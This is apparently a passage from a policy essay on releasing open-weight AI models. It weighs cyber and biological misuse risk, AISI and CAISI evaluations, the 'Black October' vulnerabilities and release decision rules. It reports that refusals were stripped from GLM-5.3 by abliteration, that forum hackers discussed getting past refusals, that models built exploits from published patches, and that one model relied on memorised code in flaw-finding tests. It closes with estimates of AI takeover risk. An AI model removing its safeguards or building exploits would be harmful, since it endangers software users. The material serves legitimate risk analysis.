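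Screening DNA orders looks quick by comparison. A company could start checking orders against the DNA of known dangerous organisms within months, and many already screen voluntarily. But a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't, even if 80% of suppliers do. Partial coverage helps more with intimate fakes, because victims avoid a large part of the harm if 80% of platforms remove them. Petropoulos and colleagues call for more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

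Universal screening requires rules, and American rules have been unstable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tied screening to federal research funding, which left out privately funded buyers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework written under it. That was just over 18 months after Biden's order, or more than four four-month windows. A binding rule would also need agreement among the countries where suppliers operate, or buyers could order from abroad.

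Some defences will therefore be ready in time only if people start work on them before a closed model shows the dangerous ability. Toner suggests improving forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, as well as delaying open release. In 2025 she thought the window for models that help novices make known pathogens had already opened, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. If she was right, defenders have had well over a year to prepare, though that time helps only if they used it to build defences.

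She also warns that a new technique might suddenly make already public models much more dangerous. Something similar happened with image models about a month after Stable Diffusion's release, when DreamBooth made almost anyone a possible target. No closed product had offered the public that ability first, so potential victims had little warning of it in the four months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

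## Do cyberattacks follow the media pattern or the catastrophic one?

So far, cyberattacks have mostly followed the media pattern. There are many of them, investigators can often detect them, and developers can repair the flaws they exploit. But millions of computers may run the same flawed program, so discovering one flaw can endanger them all at once, which is a wider threat than any single intimate fake poses. Hacking is a useful test of the whole comparison because strong open models were already public when a wave of serious software flaws became known in October 2026. As of early November, nobody appears to have publicly traced any of the October attacks to an open-weight model, though such a link would be hard to find.

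A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its developer did not intend, such as reveal private files. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured the lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results to each open model and counting the months between their releases.

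AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from problems a data analyst could solve to problems for someone with ten years in the field, and only eight were of the hardest kind. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, so it lagged by four months.

AISI then had the models attack simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty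 for setting off an alarm.

These figures measure how quickly open models caught up with the closed models of the previous winter. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. The July estimate could not measure how long open models would take to match those two models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, along with the patch for each. The model earns points for each stage of an exploit it completes. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

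GLM-5.2's refusals would have been little obstacle even to someone who left them in place. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which stated no such purpose. CAISI did not test a version without refusals.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best American models did for about half the flaws.

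### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners. It said its models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

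Z.ai's own test results suggested that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Mythos 5's 78%.

Two weeks is enough time to patch some flaws, but not to build safeguards that still work once the weights are public. Z.ai acknowledged that after the release it would have no control over how people changed or used the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning on 17 August about open-weight models with cybersecurity skills.

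Anthropic tested the model after its release and reported the results in September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the main comparison: GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce one of about 2.3, so the test can't tell the two models apart. (These success rates are far below Z.ai's 54.4%, probably because Z.ai's figure gives credit for partial progress.)

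Anthropic then used abliteration to remove the model's refusals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the altered copy refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such findings, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 highly. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American leaders. That estimate is consistent with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in early April.

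Tests by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model drew on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone has changed. That memory doesn't help with a flaw that was there from the start, so tests with planted flaws may overstate how well models find real ones.

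The computing power needed to run an altered GLM-5.3, which Tom's Hardware described as enormous, is a barrier for a home user but not for an organised group. The model's 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes at half a byte each, which is too much for a gaming card but a quarter of what a common rented server holds. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. When Anthropic's researchers gave this version public information about two known flaws, it combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. The work cost about $20 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

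### Black October

Security specialists named October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws became public within days of each other. The table lists the five main incidents of 16 to 23 October and what attackers were known to have done by early November. It draws on *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a tally by the security company Hacktron.

| Software or company | Problem | Known exploitation |
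|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs on web servers | Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that can let a stranger take over a server | Widespread attempts, and at least 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, a tool for compressing data | A flaw in how it handles memory | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Four flaws that work together, patched in August | Confirmed, including hidden cryptocurrency mining |
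| GitLab, a site for managing code | A flaw with the highest possible severity score | None reported, though attackers tried to use an earlier GitLab flaw |
| eMudhra, which certifies websites' identities | Eight compromised keys | None confirmed |

PHP2Shell caused the most alarm because PHP runs on about 70% of websites. The people who used AI to find it wanted to fix the software. Researchers at the company Calif found the flaws and built exploits in early August, partly with OpenAI's closed models, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by *WIRED* and *The Guardian*. People had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since at least 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

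Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how someone leaked details well before the patch was ready, and how volunteers had to do much of the repair work in a hurry. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement. After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and eventually millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

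Confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. PHP2Shell depends on how a server arranges its memory, which varies with the version of PHP and the programs around it, so an exploit built for one server rarely works on another. The PHP Foundation said on 24 October that it knew of no successful attack. Two days later, the security company Dream reported that attackers had taken control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

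Dream found signs that these attackers had used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron tested how well models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new server. Closed frontier models succeeded within hours, while the open models Hacktron tried failed. That makes it less likely that an open model produced the successful attacks, though a skilled person could still have used one for easier parts of the work.

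A model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with a provider, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that open models played no part. Dream reported in August that attackers used "open-source AI agents" against Taiwan's government, but those agents may have run a closed model. An agent is software that gives a model tools and instructions, and that software can be open-source even if the model is not.

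There is some evidence that hackers intend to misuse open-weight language models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that when GLM-5.2 came out in June, people on Russian-language hacking forums discussed how easily they could get past its refusals. Jason Baker, a security consultant who had followed those discussions, said that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real use were not very good. He thought that most hackers lacked the skill to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale.

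### Between a fix and its installation

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and work backwards to an exploit. Roughly,

days of exposure = days until a user installs the patch − days needed to build an exploit

or zero if that is negative. If a patch takes 20 days to reach a user and an exploit takes 30 days to build, the user is safe. If the exploit takes two days, the user is exposed for 18.

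Building an exploit used to take weeks. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws had taken a month or longer to be exploited, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. In the Anthropic study, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 18 Firefox browser patches in about 12 hours. The first was ready 18 days before the patched version reached users.

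Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that an open model could now do something similar. It gave GLM-5.3 code changes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who visited a prepared web page.

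Each of the six attacks took 12 to 48 hours to develop. All of them relied on the same previously unreported flaw, so they are not six independent successes. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000.

Epoch AI concluded that developers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and that they should avoid exposing several flaws at once that an attacker could combine. Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to do the second, according to Thomas in *Firefox*. An attacker usually has to get through two layers of Firefox's defences, and Mozilla will try to schedule fixes so that patches for the two layers are not waiting to be installed at the same time.

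Firefox is easy to patch because it updates itself and one organisation controls it. PHP is harder to patch, partly because not every version gets a full update. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists four supported versions with one, but PHP 8.1 and older got no official release, only corrected source code for some versions. Somebody also has to notice the problem, install the update and restart the server, and many small websites have nobody who does this. The same applies to firewalls and other equipment whose owners may not know it runs PHP.

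### Open models in the hands of defenders

Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face couldn't get help from closed models after the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it investigated with the open model GLM-5.2. CBS News blames the closed models' safeguards, while The Stack blames government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity.

In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

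However, the largest defensive gains on record came from closed models. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and fixed them in a single release in April. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that attackers had benefited from flaws that only months of expert work could uncover. Mozilla thought that defenders could remove all of these flaws if AI could find them cheaply, and that they now had a chance to "win, decisively".

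Later evidence is less encouraging. In November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected specialists could use, found 81 more critical flaws in Firefox. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that several generations of frontier models had already searched the same code. Each stronger model has so far found flaws that its predecessors missed, though Mozilla may still be right that the supply is finite.

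Defenders benefit from getting each new model first. If attackers get it on the same day, they have an advantage on any system that is slow to update. An open model that is behind the frontier can therefore be valuable to a defender who can't afford or access a closed one, but much less useful to someone attacking well-maintained software.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected developers use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos". In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance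 of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

A few weeks before the end of October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that these fears had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He expected that such a release would have caused more cyberattacks by accelerating the existing trend, without creating a new kind of danger.

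The October disclosures came soon afterwards. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

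Lambert's best evidence is that attackers who find a flaw still have much to do before they can cause serious harm. An attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still need to get victims to visit a web page. PHP2Shell affected most of the web and attracted millions of attempted attacks, yet investigators had confirmed few break-ins two weeks later. Joshua Saxe, who led work at Meta on testing models' hacking abilities, partly supports Lambert in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* He says people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s without one happening, and that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. But he also expects governments to further train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons.

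The quiet September that Lambert pointed to may be partly a result of Anthropic's decision not to publish the weights of Mythos Preview, which weakens Lambert's argument. GLM-5.3 may be as good at writing exploits as Mythos, but its weights were released more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and developers had used that time to repair their software. If Anthropic had published the weights in early April, anyone who downloaded them could have used Mythos against a version of Firefox that still contained the 271 flaws.

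A month without a disaster is also weak evidence that a rare one won't happen, for the same reasons that years without one are. Baker's comments suggest that attackers may need more than a month to learn to use a new model well. Lambert is right that events could prove the warnings of crippled infrastructure wrong, but it is too early to tell whether they have.

### One flaw in many places

Some features of cyberattacks resemble those of intimate fakes, and others resemble those of an engineered pathogen.

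| | Intimate fakes | Cyberattacks | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one act | Mostly the person depicted | Possibly every computer with the same flaw | Possibly anyone, through infection |
| Detection | Likely once someone shares the picture | Often possible, though quiet theft can stay hidden | Perhaps only when people fall ill |
| Repair | Removal of copies | Patches and backups, but stolen data stays stolen | Treatment and containment, but deaths are permanent |

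The first row decides whether an ordinary record can be used to predict the worst year. Suppose that each of a million websites has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. The expected number is 10,000. If the break-ins are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

so almost every year will look alike. Now suppose that all the websites run the same program and an attacker who can break into one can break into all. The expected number is still 10,000, but it consists of a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of a million.

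Real attacks fall between these extremes, though the worst can do great damage. In 2017 the Russian military launched the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread by itself to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya relied partly on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. No language model was involved, so cyberattacks had a heavy tail before AI, and the question is how much open models add to it.

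Shared software also lets defenders protect many computers at once. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, began blocking PHP2Shell attacks about nine hours before the official announcement of the flaw. One update to its filters protected websites whose owners had not yet heard of the flaw, including those of non-paying customers. Nothing comparable exists for intimate fakes, where each new picture has to be removed separately, or for a new pathogen until there is a vaccine.

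Differences between servers also limited the damage from PHP2Shell, but a capable model could remove much of that protection by adapting the exploit cheaply and automatically, as closed models did in Hacktron's tests. If open models still trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they should be able to do this by about May 2027, when many servers with older versions of PHP will probably still be unpatched.

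## What should release decisions take from the media record?

The record of image models clearly shows that people will remove safeguards, so a decision to publish a language model's weights should rest on what the model can do without them. The media record also gives a reasonable idea of how much ordinary abuse to expect. It offers almost no help with the risk of a biological attack, because a developer that waits for evidence of that harm may get none until people are dying.

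### Six steps for judging marginal risk

People who disagree about open models are often answering different questions. One person asks whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, and another asks whether it explains more than a web search would. To separate such questions, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing one specific kind of misuse:

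1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Show what open models add to the risk, compared with older technology, closed models or another baseline.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
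6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The choice of baseline in step 4 can change the answer. Stable Diffusion added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop. When the baseline is a closed model, the added risk depends on how well that model's safeguards work, which the analyst has to check.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a study of AI-generated CSAM. That harm had already begun, so there were real cases to examine.

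They also analysed two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk and few good defences for intimate imagery, but judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They did not analyse biology in the same way, though one of the seven studies they assessed, published by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, was about it. That study described the threat clearly but didn't compare a model's help with what anyone could already find online. Two other studies had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding the necessary information.

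The table applies the six steps to both threats. The imagery column mostly follows Kapoor and colleagues, and the biology column uses more recent evidence from earlier sections.

| Step | Intimate imagery | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People who make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures | A person with little training who makes and spreads a dangerous pathogen |
| Existing risk | Photoshop, face-swapping, and a Telegram bot that had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020 | Very few attacks, so estimates rest on expert judgement |
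| Existing defences | Platforms remove known images, with a nonprofit coordinating requests | Many DNA suppliers screen orders, but nobody knows how many attackers this would stop |
| Added by open models | Models of particular people that anyone can use, with many known victims | Little or no help to novices in one trial of mid-2025 models, which could not rule out a doubling of their success |
| Ease of defence | Base models run on a phone and are beyond control, but sites can remove models of real people | Some screening and stockpiling within months, vaccines over years |
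| Main uncertainty | How many images people make and never share | How many capable people want to cause a pandemic, and how much newer models would help them |

The media record fills most of the imagery column but contributes only one assumption to the biology column: that an attacker will have a copy of the model that doesn't refuse. The rest of the biology column has to come from laboratories, public health agencies and people who study terrorists.

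The evidence is still strongest for intimate imagery, as it was in 2024, but the evidence on biology and hacking has changed. Biology now has a randomized trial, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had only studies of access to information. Their low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. Defenders have mostly had the best closed models first, but GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had the patches. Developers can't rely on that estimate now, though it may have been right in 2024.

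The framework doesn't say what to do when a step is empty. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be correct, but they suggest that policymakers consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk. In practice, this lets releases go ahead until someone produces the evidence. That default is workable for intimate imagery, where evidence arrived within months, though only after the first victims had been harmed. It works less well for pandemics, because the most convincing evidence for step 4 would be an actual pandemic.

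The framework isn't meant as a complete method for making release decisions. It doesn't weigh the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of withholding a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Two decision rules

A developer can follow a rule of "release, watch and correct", which means publishing the model, counting the harm and responding to it. A developer can't recall open weights, so correcting means removing pictures, patching software, changing the law or building the next model differently. The rule suits harm that is small per act, visible and repairable. If a single act can do enormous harm, the first evidence comes only after that harm is done. If the harm is hidden, the developer has no evidence to respond to, and if it is permanent, a response helps only future victims.

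Even for image models, the rule only partly worked. Evidence of abuse came quickly, but the responses were short-lived or slow. Stability AI filtered its training data for one generation and then apparently stopped, and the American removal duty took effect almost four years after the first release. The rule works only if someone has both the power and the will to make the correction.

The alternative rule is "test before release". The developer removes the model's refusals and measures what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, then publishes the weights only if the result falls below a limit set in advance. This rule is better when a harm does not meet all three conditions, provided the test can detect the danger.

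| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release, watch and correct | No loss | Harm until society responds, plus whatever it can't repair |
| Test before release | Some delay, or the loss of all the benefits of openness if the test gives a false alarm | Little harm if the test detects the danger, full harm if it doesn't |

A simple calculation shows when testing is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the expected net harm of publishing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit of publishing a safe one. The test detects a dangerous model with probability *s* and wrongly fails a safe one with probability *f*, and the delay costs *D*. Testing is the better choice if

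*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*

Suppose that the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that the test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. If openness is worth $5 billion and the delay costs $0.5 billion, then

0.02 × 0.8 × *H* > 0.98 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.5

*H* > 92.5

so testing is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about $93 billion of harm. These inputs are invented, but they show why the same developer might sensibly publish a model that could only add to spam and test one that might help with a pathogen. They also show that a cheap test with few false alarms is worth running even for modest harms. Checking whether an image model will undress people takes an afternoon, and Stability AI could have done it in 2022.

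The calculation assumes that withholding the model prevents all the harm. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even point rises to $925 billion. The developer about to publish the most capable open model therefore has much more reason to test than a developer that is catching up.

### What a withheld model costs

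The benefit *B* is hard to estimate too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they looked at studies of open-source software and open science instead. One projected that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and another estimated that open science is worth €65 to 95 billion a year to the European Union.

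They would also overstate the loss if a developer withheld the weights but sold access to the model, because most users would still get most of the value. The loss would fall on people who need the weights themselves, such as a bank that can't send its data to another company, or a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment on a model its owner has retired. Competition between companies that host the same open model also lowers prices. Nobody keeps a list of the products and experiments that didn't happen, so the harm from excessive caution can be as hard to see as the planning of an attack.

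OpenAI tried a mixture of the two rules in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared mass-produced disinformation, so it published four versions, from smallest to largest, between February and November and watched for misuse before each larger release. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it found no evidence of misuse during that time. Delaying the largest version by nine months was a fairly small sacrifice, and it made sense for disinformation, which only works if people publish it. A staged release would give less warning about pathogens, because if a small model can't help an attacker, its release won't show whether a larger one could.

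### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in some areas, and reports followed that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that makes the argument about defenders discussed earlier in connection with hacking. More than 70 companies signed it at first, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

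The signatories' best argument is that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Someone can still steal or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for problems and develop safeguards. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which amounts to releasing models, watching for harm and correcting problems as they appear.

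The media record supports this for harms like those in the record, but the signatories rely on a different precedent, open-source software. Volunteers have made that software more secure by finding flaws and publishing fixes, which users install because they want them, but someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want them restored. The signatories acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, which is a serious problem for any proposal to wait for demonstrated harm.

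Many of them also have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many supporters want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also signed, although the same article cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

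Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups. He said that whether open models pose an extra risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

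His case against waiting for demonstrated harm rests on biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well. Evidence about fake pictures doesn't bear on that claim, which depends on how much models help people in a laboratory. The one large trial found that models from mid-2025 helped little.

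Mandatory tests can be inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic could add safeguards and keep monitoring the model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it before knowing how dangerous it is. A testing law would have to specify whether an inconclusive result blocks the release.

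The tests would also have to be worldwide, as Amodei says. He thinks China might agree because a biological attack would threaten it too. Without an agreement, the tests would hold back American open models while anyone could still download Chinese ones. Anthropic would gain from that because it sells closed models, so its critics have reason to be suspicious, but this commercial interest is not evidence that Amodei is wrong about viruses.

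### Leading indicators

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had proposed something less demanding in 2024. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet. The government would watch "leading indicators", measurements that warn of a risk before the harm occurs. The most useful one is what the best closed models can do, since open models are likely to do the same within months or years.

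The media record partly supports watching closed models to anticipate what open models will do. An agency that watched only closed models would have had four months' warning of Stable Diffusion from DALL-E 2, but it would have missed DreamBooth, the method that put private individuals at risk.

It might also have left out Stable Diffusion, which had about one billion parameters, because the presidential order behind the report excluded models with fewer than 10 billion. NTIA acknowledged that size can be a poor guide to ability, especially for models that generate images or video.

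The warning time has also shrunk. In comments to the agency, outside groups mostly estimated that open models were six to 18 months behind. The gap is now about four months, so action has to follow an indicator much faster.

American policy since then has moved away from monitoring open models directly. President Trump revoked the order behind the agency's report, and in June 2026 he signed his own, which set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told AI companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exemption applies "at least for now". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

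A review of closed models could still serve as a leading indicator for open ones. But it can't show whether dangerous material was filtered out of a particular open model's training data. It also helps hospitals and DNA suppliers prepare only if someone tells them the results, and the review framework may stay private. The government's testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, it has no permanent director, and in August Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

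### Openness in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how well its developer has shown it to be safe. They reject outright the argument that a clean record shows safety, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. They also point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any evaluation. Common standards would remove the advantage a company gains by being less careful.

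Tiered release would give developers an option between publishing a model and keeping it closed when a test is inconclusive. A developer might publish a model that is clearly too weak to help an attacker, offer an uncertain one only to researchers and defenders whose identity it has checked, and keep a clearly dangerous one closed. Z.ai used a version of the middle tier when it limited access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

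The middle tier works only if the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, to researchers who applied and accepted a licence. Someone soon leaked them to the public.

Safety is hard to demonstrate because nobody can show the absence of a very small risk. A strict regulator could keep every strong model in the middle tier forever, and a lenient one could accept a few multiple-choice tests as proof. The regulator has to set the limit by judging how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit.

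Testing is compatible with releasing more open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The leading companies don't publish even their older models now, so the proposal would increase openness.

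Such a model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute believes some models can meet both requirements but concedes the range is narrow. That range could disappear if the best Chinese open models become dangerous, because an American model that matched them would then fail its evaluation.

### A hundred thousand expected deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had that ability. Even so, he doesn't conclude that developers should withhold open models.

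Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

so his total needs a chance of about 0.3%, or an average pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Righetti's example had a larger increase in probability, 0.85 percentage points, but only 12,000 extra deaths, because the average epidemic in it killed about 1.4 million people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how deadly an amateur's pathogen would be, and the media record has no bearing on that.

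Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which makes the yearly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of openness are that large. To match the cost, open models would have to add roughly 0.1 to 1% to the economy beyond what the same models would add if they were closed.

What changes his conclusion is a larger danger. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually escape human control and take over, and that perhaps 20% of people will die from this and related causes. Open models might reduce that risk, because researchers outside the big companies can retrain them and study their internal workings, and because the public sees what AI can do. With a world population of 8 billion, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and

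100,000 / 1,600,000,000 = 1 / 16,000

so a year of open release would save more lives than it cost if it reduced those expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000.

That is a tiny improvement, which makes the argument look strong, but an equally small change in the other direction would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether openness helps or hurts on balance. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing only models too small to help a terrorist.

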